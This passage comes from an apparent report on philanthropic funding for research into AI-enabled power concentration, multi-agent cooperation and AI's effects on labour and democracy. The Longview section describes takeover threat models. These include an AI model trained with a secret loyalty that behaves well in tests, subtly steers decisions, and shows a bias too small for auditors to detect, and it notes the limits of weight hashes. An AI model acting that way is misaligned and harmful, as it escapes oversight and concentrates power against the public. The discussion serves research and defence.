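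Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, helped pay for the expansion of Longview, one of the few big alternatives to it. Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy* (2024) records a grant of almost $16 million for operating costs, which Coefficient Giving recommended under its old name. This doesn't give Coefficient Giving a say in Longview's recommendations, but Longview would have to replace the money if that support stopped. Longview says its teams cover work that other funders can't or won't support because of limits on staff, expertise or risk. Power concentration seems to be an example, since Coefficient Giving's call on AI governance did not list it.

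### How a small group could take control

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes three mechanisms, which closely resemble those in *AI-Enabled Coups*:

- **Automated staff.** AI could replace the soldiers, officials and judges who might otherwise refuse orders.
- **Exclusive access.** The people in charge of the best AI could keep it for themselves and outmatch everyone else in cyberattacks, weapons research or political strategy.
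- **Singular loyalty.** An AI model could put the interests of one person or small group above the law and every other duty, either openly or in secret.

A secret loyalty might lead to a takeover if the head of an AI company had a model trained to favour him. The model would obey the law whenever that helped him, so it would behave well in ordinary tests, and government departments and businesses would adopt it. In close decisions, such as which bidder deserves a contract or which complaint to investigate first, it would slightly favour his interests. Longview worries about "millions of subtle steers" like these.

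Small biases could be very hard to detect. Suppose the model handles a million close decisions, half of which an honest official would settle in the executive's favour. If the model favours him 51% of the time, he gains 10,000 decisions. Even an auditor who knew the honest rate was 50% would need to check about 20,000 cases to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, but nobody would know that rate. Corrupting thousands of human officials would be riskier for the executive, because any of them could reveal it.

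The executive gains the money and allies to block an inquiry as his rivals lose contracts and complaints against him stall. Investigators might even use his model to sort the evidence.

Longview fears that a regime of this kind could last for generations. Dictatorships can end when the leader dies, a foreign power intervenes or citizens rebel. AI could keep pursuing a dead leader's aims, and overwhelming military strength would deter foreign intervention and rebellion.

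Longview considers it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps toward extreme power concentration could happen within five years, but acknowledges having no detailed forecasts. A researcher is raising money on Manifund for a project that would do some of the missing work, *Detailed threat models for AI enabled extreme power concentration*, and plans to lead it half-time with a part-time collaborator. The project's small scale suggests the research is at an early stage.

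### The twelve priority areas

Longview invited proposals in twelve areas, which fall into eight approaches. The questions below are examples of what an applicant might ask.

| Approach | Longview's priority areas | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research and monitoring | Foundational research; situation monitoring | How could outsiders discover a secret agreement between a government and an AI company? |
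| Technical integrity | AI integrity and secret loyalties | How can an auditor tell whether a model secretly serves one person? |
| Law and state oversight | Company policies; law-following AI; oversight of AI in government | Should AI refuse an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down? |
| Weapons and surveillance | Autonomous weapons; mass surveillance | Who should command a network of armed drones, so that no one person controls them all? |
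| Political economy | Political economy for a changed world | How could a country make AI development secure without nationalising it? |
| Citizens' tools | AI tools to inform and empower citizens | Can AI give a local journalist a reliable research team? |
| Computing power | Building compute in democracies | Does it matter which countries host the data centres? |
| Field-building | Training, events and public resources | How can more lawyers and political scientists enter the field? |

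Some of the suggested defences address only part of a problem. For example, a developer could register a hash, a short code calculated from a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). If someone later altered the weights, the code would no longer match, but it would not reveal tampering that happened before registration. Longview also suggests logs of training data, which might reveal that earlier tampering. It told applicants to consider the danger that a state could misuse such inspections to control how companies train their models.

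Law-following AI has a similar difficulty. A model that refuses every order it thinks a court might overturn would be acting as a judge, and could prevent a legitimate government from functioning. But if it accepts every order that has an official justification, it would offer little protection against a president who controls the officials. An order can also be lawful and still concentrate power. Longview Philanthropy wanted guidance on these cases and technical work to make models follow the resulting rules.

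Longview suggested requiring government agencies to keep their AI agents' records so that a court could later learn who ordered what. It planned to focus on democracies because it thought it had much less chance of changing how authoritarian governments use AI.

In the political economy area, Longview invites work on the intelligence curse and on new systems of taxation and redistribution. This gives economists a second chance to fill the main gap left by the Future of Life Institute's round.

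### What applicants could get

Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. A grant at the top of both ranges would total $3 million, three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's entire round. Longview was willing to make grants outside these ranges and to offer larger renewals to successful projects. It did not state a total budget for the call or name the donors behind it.

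Longview asked for a short application consisting of a 300-word proposal, a budget and the key people's CVs, so researchers without professional fundraisers could compete. Companies could also apply if they published the results free of charge before using them commercially. Universities could charge overheads of up to 10% of a project's direct costs, or $50,000 on $500,000 of research. A university that normally charges more would have to absorb the difference.

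Longview also offered career funding to people who wanted to enter the field but didn't yet have a project. The funding would typically last three months, though strong applicants could ask for up to a year. It might free a law professor from teaching or let a former intelligence officer study the oversight of military AI. Only a few dozen people work on power concentration, so a handful of successful career changes could noticeably alter the field's research. Recipients would also be freer to choose their questions than someone with a grant for a stated project.

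### What the boundaries leave out

Longview Philanthropy wanted proposals to focus tightly on extreme concentration of power through AI, not on "adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". There is a good case for this focus, because few people work on extreme concentration, and a broad call about AI and power could attract hundreds of proposals on subjects that already have funders. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), for instance, offers $10 million for community-led work on labour, education and culture.

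The drawback is that present inequalities may be an early stage of extreme ones, and Hadshar has suggested that early may be the best time to intervene. As with Coefficient Giving's governance call, someone studying hiring software and trade unions would have to connect the work to a much larger danger, which is harder than connecting a secretly loyal model to a coup. Longview does accept work on defences that aren't specific to AI, so a study of how courts resist an overreaching government could qualify if it addressed a clear mechanism.

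Research on gradual disempowerment fits the call only partly. Longview's definition of the problem requires a small group to end up in control, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry about an economy that no human controls. A researcher could study lost wages and tax revenue under political economy. A project on how culture might drift away from human interests, with nobody benefiting, would fit much less well.

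Longview also preferred projects that produce something useful within months. This makes sense if the dangerous steps could come within five years, because a careful book published in 2031 might be too late. Early results also let a funder stop paying for a bad idea sooner. But some structural changes are only visible over several years. The Future of Life Institute allowed projects of up to three years, twice the top of Longview's typical range, which better suits an index of government power that needs repeated measurements. Longview said it was open to long projects, but applicants would need to explain why they couldn't deliver sooner.

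Partisan proposals and attempts to influence elections were ineligible. Longview operates for charitable purposes under American tax law, which bars charities from campaigning for candidates. The rule also makes practical sense because safeguards against coups need support from all parties, and a safeguard that seems aimed at the current president may not outlast a change of government. But the rule could discourage legitimate research. A scholar who compares how recent administrations have used AI for surveillance may find that one party's record is much worse. That finding wouldn't make the study partisan, but an applicant who expects it might choose a safer subject, such as hypothetical or foreign governments.

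Longview also expected applicants to consider the possibility that AI will keep improving at least as fast as it has recently through the rest of the decade. That is sensible for a funder preparing for much more powerful AI. But the Future of Life Institute had a similar rule, so researchers who think the technology companies exaggerate had poor prospects in both public calls on this subject.

### Would more data centres in democracies disperse power?

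Longview argues that power is less likely to become dangerously concentrated if several allied democracies host the computing power for advanced AI and together stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. It therefore favours ambitious data-centre construction in those countries.

A government has some power over the data centres it hosts, since it can tax them, inspect them or cut off their electricity. Spreading data centres across a dozen countries could therefore make it harder for any one country to act alone. But ownership matters too. If five democracies each host a fifth of the world's computing power, the Herfindahl index by country is 0.2. If two companies each own half of that computing power, the index by owner is 0.5, wherever the data centres are.

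Longview's two aims can also conflict. An alliance far ahead of its rivals has less to fear from foreign dictators, but its most powerful member, or the company that supplies all the members, has more to gain from seizing control. Longview also warns in the call that AI could remove the limits on democratic governments and that governments could come to rely on AI income instead of their citizens. More data centres would make both easier unless oversight improved too.

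The policy could still be right if autocracies would otherwise build the data centres. In this area, Longview suggests research on where computing power is located and how that affects the concentration of power. Such research could find that ownership matters more than location. An applicant who expects that finding might reasonably wonder whether to apply under a heading that already recommends building data centres.

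### Awards so far

By late November 2026, Longview had not announced any awards from the call or said how many people applied. It planned to assess proposals as they arrived, so some recipients may already have their money. Outsiders cannot yet compare the call's twelve areas with what Longview funded.

It is also unclear who will be responsible for power concentration at Longview. Longview Philanthropy's *About* lists ten people in AI grantmaking, several of whom specialise in security, digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) or ways to verify how people use AI chips. None of the ten profiles mentions power concentration, although some don't name a speciality. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, another job notice, says grantmakers can run calls and recruit founders to fill gaps they have identified. A specialist with that freedom could continue work on power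 concentration after this round.

### Forethought's offer to newcomers

Forethought also invited people to enter the field, through its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*. The deadline was 1 February 2026, five months before Longview's. Applicants didn't need a project or the right expertise. Forethought was open to paying them as contractors, giving them seed money or introducing them to other funders. It could also offer conversations with experts, visits to its Oxford offices and help finding a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money for a project with no legal status of its own.

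This kind of help could reach people whom a funding call misses. A specialist in military procurement, for example, may know a lot about how governments buy AI but not know which questions about coups are still open. A few conversations at Forethought could help them use that knowledge to write a proposal for Longview.

It also gives Forethought some influence over the proposals that funders see. Forethought took its suggestions for newcomers from its own report on coups. They were rules for legitimate uses of AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to spread knowledge and control among more people. Forethought said the list wasn't exhaustive and welcomed other approaches. Still, newcomers without an idea are likely to start with one of Forethought's, and Forethought is much more interested in deliberate seizures of power than in the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues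 describe.

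## The Cooperative AI Foundation: grants on how many AI systems interact

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity founded in 2021, pays for research on what happens when many AI systems deal with each other and with people. Its grant lists up to July 2025 show 17 grants worth about $3.7 million, most of them for computer science at American universities. None is about who owns AI or what happens to workers. In 2026 the foundation joined a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, alongside Google DeepMind and other funders.

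### Why interaction is a structural question

A group of AI systems can cause harm even if each one does what its owner wants. Two self-driving cars from different makers may each have a sensible rule for giving way but still crash because the rules don't match. Two pricing programs may each learn that undercutting the other starts a price war, and keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude.

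Shared resources are the easiest case to put numbers on. Suppose five AI systems each run a fishing boat on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever is left at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Each boat can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the boats empty the lake in the third. By then they have caught 160 tons, compared with the 600 they would have caught in a year at 10 tons each per month.

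Each boat can still gain by taking too much. If one boat takes 20 tons while the other four take 10 each, the fleet has to catch 20 tons less the next month to let the lake recover. Split equally, that reduction is 4 tons per boat. The boat that took 20 tons ends up 6 tons ahead, and the other four lose 16 tons between them.

This passes the rough test for a structural cause implied by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's paper, because the lake still runs out of fish in the third month if four boats take 12 tons each and one careful owner sticks to 10. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the paper, is a trustee of the foundation.

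### Macroscopic Ventures and the $15 million

The foundation's money came from a Swiss nonprofit that has changed its name twice. The nonprofit began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

The reported gift of $15 million is well supported. The donor stated on an early website of the Cooperative AI Foundation that it had committed that sum, and the foundation's job notice, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), gives the same figure under the donor's current name, Macroscopic. Neither source shows how much of that commitment Macroscopic has paid so far.

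Macroscopic's interest in the subject comes partly from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that tries to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. One of its main worries is conflict between advanced AI systems. For example, two systems acting for rival states might threaten each other, each wrongly expecting the other to back down. Making each system loyal to its own side wouldn't prevent this. The center's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* examines how developers could agree in advance to avoid such bargaining failures.

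In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk's staff advised the donor on grants and the donor gave the group about $1.24 million, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's published list of prospective trustees that year included the group's chair, Ruairi Donnelly. Jesse Clifton, who led the group's research on the causes of conflict, is now a grantmaker at Macroscopic and a trustee of the foundation, so the donor still has a say in how the foundation is run.

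Macroscopic also funds work on misuse of AI by "malevolent or fanatical actors", according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. This work is much closer to the topic of AI-enabled coups. Macroscopic has supported the Institute for Law and AI and was an early investor in Anthropic. Manifund's figure of $100 million for Macroscopic in 2026 probably overstates its AI safety grants, because that amount is a ceiling that also covers investments and animal welfare, according to its profile on the job site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*.

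### The published grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants in December 2024 and added five in July 2025, when it had made four more that it had not yet described. The smallest of the 17 was £10,000, for a project at University College London on steering how other AI agents learn. The two largest, to Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, were $500,000 each. The median was a little under $200,000.

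The table sorts the grants by their main approach. Some would fit in two rows, such as a Harvard project that uses machine learning to solve a problem from game theory. Foreign currencies are converted at $1.27 to the pound, $1.08 to the euro and $0.10 to the Swedish krona.

| Main approach | Grants | Amount | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning experiments and benchmarks | 10 | $2.02m | 55% | A contest in which AI agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners |
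| Human judgement and negotiation | 2 | $0.71m | 19% | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
| Game theory and the theory of intention | 2 | $0.62m | 17% | A new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon |
| Social choice (how groups combine preferences) | 1 | $0.23m | 6% | Policy aggregation |
| Coercion and international security | 2 | $0.10m | 3% | Ways to measure how well AI can coerce people |

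Universities host 15 of the 17 projects. American universities have more than four-fifths of the money, and Harvard alone has three grants.

The total is about a quarter of the $15 million. The foundation also pays for staff, events and fellowships, and its donor sometimes funds the same people directly. The foundation's *Announcements* shows that the Carnegie Mellon laboratory was due to receive $3 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research on top of the foundation's $500,000. The foundation's grants alone therefore understate what this donor has spent on the subject.

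### GovSim: can AI agents share a lake?

The lake example comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which tested 15 language models in a simulation called GovSim. In each run, five copies of one model share a resource for up to 12 simulated months. They choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then discuss it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

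Eight of the 13 models in the main results never made the resource last the full year. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than those that could.

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents failed to foresee what would happen if everyone behaved as they did, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives the agents the result of a calculation that many of them got wrong, which may explain as much of the improvement as moral reasoning does.

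These models are now old, and newer ones are much better at planning, so the survival rates are weak evidence about current AI. Another experiment may hold up better, because the difficulty came from one agent's aims, which better arithmetic wouldn't fix. The researchers added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Successful runs fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15, and the catch was shared much less equally. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

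The foundation gave $293,574 to Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of the paper's lead authors, to study how such norms emerge. GovSim also had other support. Piatti and colleagues thank German, Swiss and American public funders, and Zhijing Jin held fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

Researchers have since begun to study how AI agents govern themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) does this using GovSim, and cites work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation among AI agents. This research could eventually help explain how one system comes to control a group of AI systems, although GovSim's simulated lake does not include police, courts or shareholders.

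### Policy aggregation: whose wishes should an AI system follow?

Ariel Procaccia of Harvard received $233,264 to study how an AI system could serve many people who want different things. The obvious method is to add up everyone's scores for each option, but the result depends on the scale each person uses.

Suppose an AI system runs a town's buses, and two residents score two timetables. Ana gives the first 10 and the second 4, while Ben gives them 2 and 7. The first timetable wins 12 to 11. If Ben's scores double to 4 and 14, the second wins 18 to 14, although his preferences haven't changed. Software that infers people's preferences from their behaviour can't determine which set of scores is right.

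Voting avoids this because it uses only the order of each person's preferences. But an AI system has too many possible policies (rules for what to do in every situation) for anyone to rank. With 50 situations and two possible actions in each, there are more than a quadrillion policies.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) gets around this problem with geometry. It represents each policy as a point in a many-sided shape, where the point's position shows how often the system would take each action in each situation. If Ana prefers a policy to 90% of the shape's volume, she gives it a score of 0.9. Adding these scores across people gives a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.

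The same geometry can protect minorities. Under one rule, a group with 60% of the people can block a policy if its members all prefer the same 40% or so of the alternatives to it. A group with 20% must agree on about 80% of the alternatives, so it can block only policies that its members find especially bad. The voting rules are hard to compute, but standard optimisation software made them practical. In experiments, Alamdari and colleagues got the most appealing results from quantile fairness, whose goal is a policy that everyone ranks reasonably high.

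*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) extends this kind of work to text. The method chooses among possible group statements by maximising the product of people's utilities, then derives the probability of each next word from that choice. The product is zero if any person's utility is zero, so the method favours statements that give everyone something.

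These methods could make an AI system fairer to the people whose preferences it counts. But a company or government that controls the system could still choose to leave people out or ignore its results. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the system has learned everyone's preferences accurately.

### What the grants leave out

None of the 17 descriptions mentions the ownership of AI, jobs, wages, taxes or control of a state. The two projects in the table's last row come closest to these topics. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is studying coercion, partly because an AI system that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is studying how interacting AI agents could affect international security.

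The Cooperative AI Foundation's technical remit accounts for only part of the gap. The foundation defines cooperative intelligence as the skills needed for cooperation between "humans, machines, or organisations", and its definition of advanced AI includes the people and organisations around the systems. Research on how workers could bargain with the owners of an automated company, or on whether AI agents help a dominant firm keep out competitors, would fit that wording. The foundation's board includes Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and policy, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Its blog lists a 2026 workshop on AI for democracy.

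The foundation's network may explain more. Three of its advisers, Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, lead or co-lead projects that received 31% of the money. They may have become advisers after winning their grants, and overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. But a foundation that finds applicants through computer scientists will mostly get applications from people in that field. Timing matters too, since most of these grants came before the main 2025 papers on disempowerment and coups.

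Technical researchers may also care about power without studying it directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduces 14 students chosen from 240 applicants. One of them, Alistair Letcher of Oxford, thinks alignment between AI and humanity is less urgent than alignment between AI's owners "and the rest of us". He is currently working on making AI agents more robust and easier to interpret.

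### The $10 million call

In June 2026 the foundation announced a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is supporting it. The call offers up to $10 million, 2.7 times the combined value of the 17 earlier grants.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) names four subjects:

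- Realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces.
- The behaviour of large groups of agents, including how they fail and what they can do together that none can do alone.
- The security of systems that establish an agent's identity, reputation and commitments.
- Ways to monitor groups of agents and limit the harm they do.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce awards in the autumn. The foundation's blog had none by 9 September.

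The call is for research on agents that belong to different owners, which raises questions about power. For example, an economist could test whether a marketplace of AI agents tends to end up under one company's control. ARIA argues in the plan for its own programme, one of three papers that inspired the call, that secure contracts between agents could preserve pluralism by removing the need for middlemen. But the call excludes research aimed at advocating a particular policy or law, so the economist would need other funding to campaign for breaking up a dominant company.

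Schmidt Sciences manages the call. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, it caps overheads at 10% and usually pays for one year at a time, with later payments depending on progress. Like Longview's preference for quick results, these rules favour experiments over slow studies of institutions.

Google DeepMind's involvement could improve the research, because a company that builds agents knows a lot about how they will operate. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that no laboratory can solve these problems alone and that independent researchers are essential. The company's involvement also gives a developer a part in setting the questions, which is an obvious conflict of interest if the research concerns Google's market power. Each of the three papers behind the call came from one of the funders, including Google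 DeepMind.

Two of the rules offer some protection. Applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, which should stop Google from using charitable money for ordinary product research. Funders can also pay for different projects, so ARIA or Schmidt Sciences could support a proposal that Google DeepMind doesn't want to fund. Each funder may add its own conditions to an award.

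Developers and philanthropists have pooled money before. From late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported a fund of more than $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and others, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Cooperative AI Foundation already had two trustees from Google DeepMind, Dafoe and Thore Graepel, when it launched the new call.

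The foundation also wants to depend less on Macroscopic. In 2026 it advertised for a chief executive who could build "a diversified funding base", and *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would start in October. If much of the new money comes from AI developers, the foundation may find it harder to fund research on what those developers own and control.

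## Foundations that fund work on corporate power, labour and democracy

Another group of American foundations came to AI from civil rights, labour and media policy. Ten of them formed a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. Two later announcements name recipients for $18 million. These foundations also worry that a few people will control AI, but they mostly fund advocacy, journalism and organising. Humanity AI's open call excludes projects that only do research.

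### Humanity AI's pledge and its awards

The members had quite different interests before they joined. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes the Mellon and Doris Duke foundations as supporters of the humanities, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network as opponents of inequality, and the Mozilla Foundation and Siegel Family Endowment as funders of fairer technology. The MacArthur and Packard foundations are large and give to many causes. The other two of the ten members are the Lumina and Kapor foundations. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair the coalition (Omidyar Network, 2025).

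According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, each member has committed to making grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A foundation could therefore meet the pledge by funding only work on artists' copyright. Members make some grants through a pooled fund and others on their own with input from the group, as Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reported. The founders didn't say how much of the $500 million would go through each route.

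The pooled fund announced its first awards in May 2026. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million set aside for a later open call. The remaining $8 million consists of ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million for AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The project will begin by bringing communities together in libraries to discuss how they could direct the development and use of AI.

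MacArthur has also awarded $10 million of its own, which it itemises in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. The table shows these awards alongside those of two other programmes described below.

| Programme | Headline figure | Awards to named recipients | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, all members | $500m over five years | At least $18m | Future grants, and other members' own grants |
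| Its pooled fund, May 2026 | More than $18m | $8m | The open call |
| MacArthur's own grants for Humanity AI | $10m | $10m | None |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, 2025 | $75.8m | $63.4m | Not explained |
| Mozilla's AI and democracy cohort | $1m | $0.5m | Later grants to two of the ten teams |

The announcements list awards but don't show how much money recipients have received. The $18 million is 3.6% of Humanity AI's five-year pledge, although almost a quarter of that period has passed. The true share is probably higher, because the other members may have made their own grants. The coalition also had no executive director until July 2026, when it appointed Beth Goldberg, who had spent eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops public-interest technology (Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026)).

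It's harder to know how much of the $500 million is new. Divided equally, it comes to $10 million per member per year, a small sum for Ford, which has a $16 billion endowment. Ford was already funding this kind of work. Its core support for the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, began eight months before the coalition did. If Ford renews that grant and counts it towards the pledge, the total will rise without any new money for research.

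### From policy institutes to community groups

The first pooled grants went mostly to established organisations, including AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute. AI Now will work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. TechEquity will press the industry to spread its wealth more widely, and Student Defense will advise colleges on adopting AI. Neither monopoly nor the ownership of AI appears in the 11 stated purposes, though AI Now and TechEquity could easily study both.

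Humanity AI (2026) used its open call to seek projects in which the people most affected by AI set the goals, and applicants who had never thought of themselves as having a part in shaping the technology. It gives the example of a coalition of workers fighting AI surveillance at their workplace. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years. The call ran from 10 September to 21 October, and Humanity AI had not announced any awards by early December.

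The call covers education, labour and culture, but not democracy or security, the two areas of the original pledge most relevant to AI-enabled coups. It also excludes training people to use AI, promoting particular AI tools, and research that doesn't advance community leadership and action. An economist who wanted to measure how fast wages are falling as a share of national income would need to partner with a union or a similar group.

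MacArthur's own grants suit such an economist better. They include $1 million for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, partly for research on measuring AI's effect on the economy and workforce, and $2 million for a forum on AI and social science at the London School of Economics. The members' separate budgets may therefore matter more to researchers than the pooled fund.

### McGovern and Mozilla

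The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, based in Boston, isn't a founding member of Humanity AI. In 2025 it reported $75.8 million in "charitable spend" and 149 grants. That is slightly more than the $73.5 million that Philanthropy News Digest reported for 2024 in *McGovern Foundation awards $73.5 million for human-centered AI*. If Manifund's table of AI safety funders included the 2025 money, McGovern would rank second for that year, ahead of Longview.

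Most of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's money helps people use AI or learn about it. The foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* lists all 149 grants, which add up to $63.4 million. The foundation also has technical staff who advise its grantees, which may explain part of the $12.4 million not on the list. Judging by their stated purposes, 24 of the grants, worth $10.7 million (17% of the listed money), are for governing AI, challenging its use or anticipating its effects. The rest pay for things like forecasts for solar power in India, chatbots for patients and AI tools for local newspapers.

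Even the 17% is a generous estimate of spending on power, because it includes work on child safety and on health regulation. Four grants come closer, and together they are worth $1.45 million, or 2.3% of the list:

- Amnesty International received $750,000, mainly for its work on automated government.
- TechTonic Justice received $250,000 to help low-income communities influence decisions about AI.
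- Fundación Karisma received $200,000 for a Latin American coalition on digital welfare systems.
- Blue Star Families, a charity for military families, received $250,000 to bring experts together on how AI could change state power.

The last is the closest to research on AI-enabled coups. None of the four is about who owns AI companies.

McGovern sometimes funds both governments' use of AI and scrutiny of that use. Its $850,000 grant to Recidiviz, which builds AI tools for state prison systems, is larger than its grant to Amnesty. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* describes the foundation's focus as helping communities and public institutions build AI that meets real needs. On that view, capable public bodies are a check on private power. But better software could also make a government stronger without making it more accountable.

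The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, is more interested in building alternatives to the big companies' products. Its executive director complained in *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) that a handful of platforms control how people learn and communicate. Mozilla promised $50,000 each to ten projects on AI and democracy, which are working tools rather than studies, and another $250,000 each to two of them later.

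The Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* drew 1,073 applications from 114 countries, more than 100 for each place. Muehlhauser, at Coefficient Giving, had complained of receiving no promising applications for most of the work he wanted to fund. The number of applications to Mozilla doesn't measure their quality, but it suggests that many people will work on AI and democracy for modest sums if a funder doesn't ask them to connect the work to catastrophe.

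### Where the two traditions differ

The word "security" means different things in the two traditions. Humanity AI's security area covers driverless cars and automated decisions about loans, which already affect people. In Coefficient Giving's governance call, security meant protecting AI models, partly because a stolen model could help someone cause a catastrophe later.

The contrast in time horizon has exceptions. McGovern spent $1.7 million on four grants for foresight, including $1 million for the Council on Foreign Relations. Coefficient Giving's global health call, which offers grants from under $100,000 to $10 million (fundsforNGOs, *RFPs*, 2026), covers jobs and health as well as more distant change. Funders who worry about the more distant harm often want quicker results. Longview's typical grant lasts at most 18 months, while Humanity AI allows three years.

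The best argument for starting with present harms is that people can investigate them. A journalist can obtain the contract for a welfare algorithm and interview people it wrongly cut off. The Pulitzer Center, a Humanity AI grantee that supports journalism, gives reporters up to $25,000 each for such work. It says earlier fellows' reporting led to new legislation in Brazil and produced evidence for lawsuits. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* contrasts this "real and current impact" with the "extinction narratives" it accuses big technology companies of promoting.

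That accusation doesn't refute the case for working on future harms. Some of the people who warn about extinction run AI companies, but a warning can serve a company's interests and still be right. A coup has no victims until it happens, and the courts that would hear their complaints might not survive it. A call like Longview's, which discourages work on existing inequalities, is weak on evidence. Nobody can interview a victim of a secretly loyal AI model, so funders have to rely on arguments about what such a model might do.

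The traditions also differ on whose knowledge counts. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* argues that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in its future, and describes the grants as building power rather than paying for commentary. Two calls with different audiences closed in the same week of October 2026. Humanity AI offered $10 million and asked for workers, artists, students and teachers. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a joint call with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million to "researchers, writers, builders and conveners". Both funders aim to give more people a say in AI, Astralis by involving a larger number of democracies and Humanity AI by involving more of the people within one.

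A nurse knows whether scheduling software leaves a ward short of staff, which a policy researcher might never learn, but she can't tell whether someone has tampered with the model behind it. A funder worried about both problems would need to support the nurse's union and a laboratory that audits models, and few of the calls described so far would readily fund the two together.

Each tradition also relies on insiders to describe its field. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) has three authors. Two work for the Packard Foundation, and the third used to work for the Ford Foundation and sits on the board of TechTonic Justice. They disclose these ties, just as 80,000 Hours discloses its funding from Coefficient Giving. A researcher whose subject appears in neither tradition's account may find it hard to persuade a funder that the subject exists.

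### How each would study a monopoly

Suppose one company supplied 70% of the AI used in American schools, hospitals and government offices, and three rivals supplied 10% each. A researcher in the labour and civil rights tradition would probably ask what hospitals pay, how the software affects nurses' jobs and how much the company spends on lobbying. The Ford Foundation already supports AI Now's research on "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". Ford's public record lists the grant as $0, which is evidently wrong, so the grant can't be included in any total. Humanity AI could pay nurses to negotiate rules for the company's software, and Mozilla could pay a small team to build an open replacement.

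A researcher funded by Longview would ask whether an AI company keeps its best models for itself, or whether those models secretly serve its chief executive. The Future of Life Institute has paid for a framework on national security in antitrust cases. The Foresight Institute, which supports work on AI safety and other technologies, prefers to create alternatives. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* warns about the centralisation of computing power, talent and decisions, and offers grants, computing power and office space in San Francisco and Berlin.

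The question a researcher asks affects which remedy looks successful. If a court splits the large company into two equal firms, the Herfindahl index for this market falls from 0.52 to 0.275, which an antitrust researcher would see as a big improvement. But both new firms would probably start with copies of the same model. If that model was secretly loyal to the old chief executive, the models serving 70% of the market would still be loyal to him. An audit for secret loyalties could detect that, but it would pass an honest monopolist that overcharges every hospital in the country.

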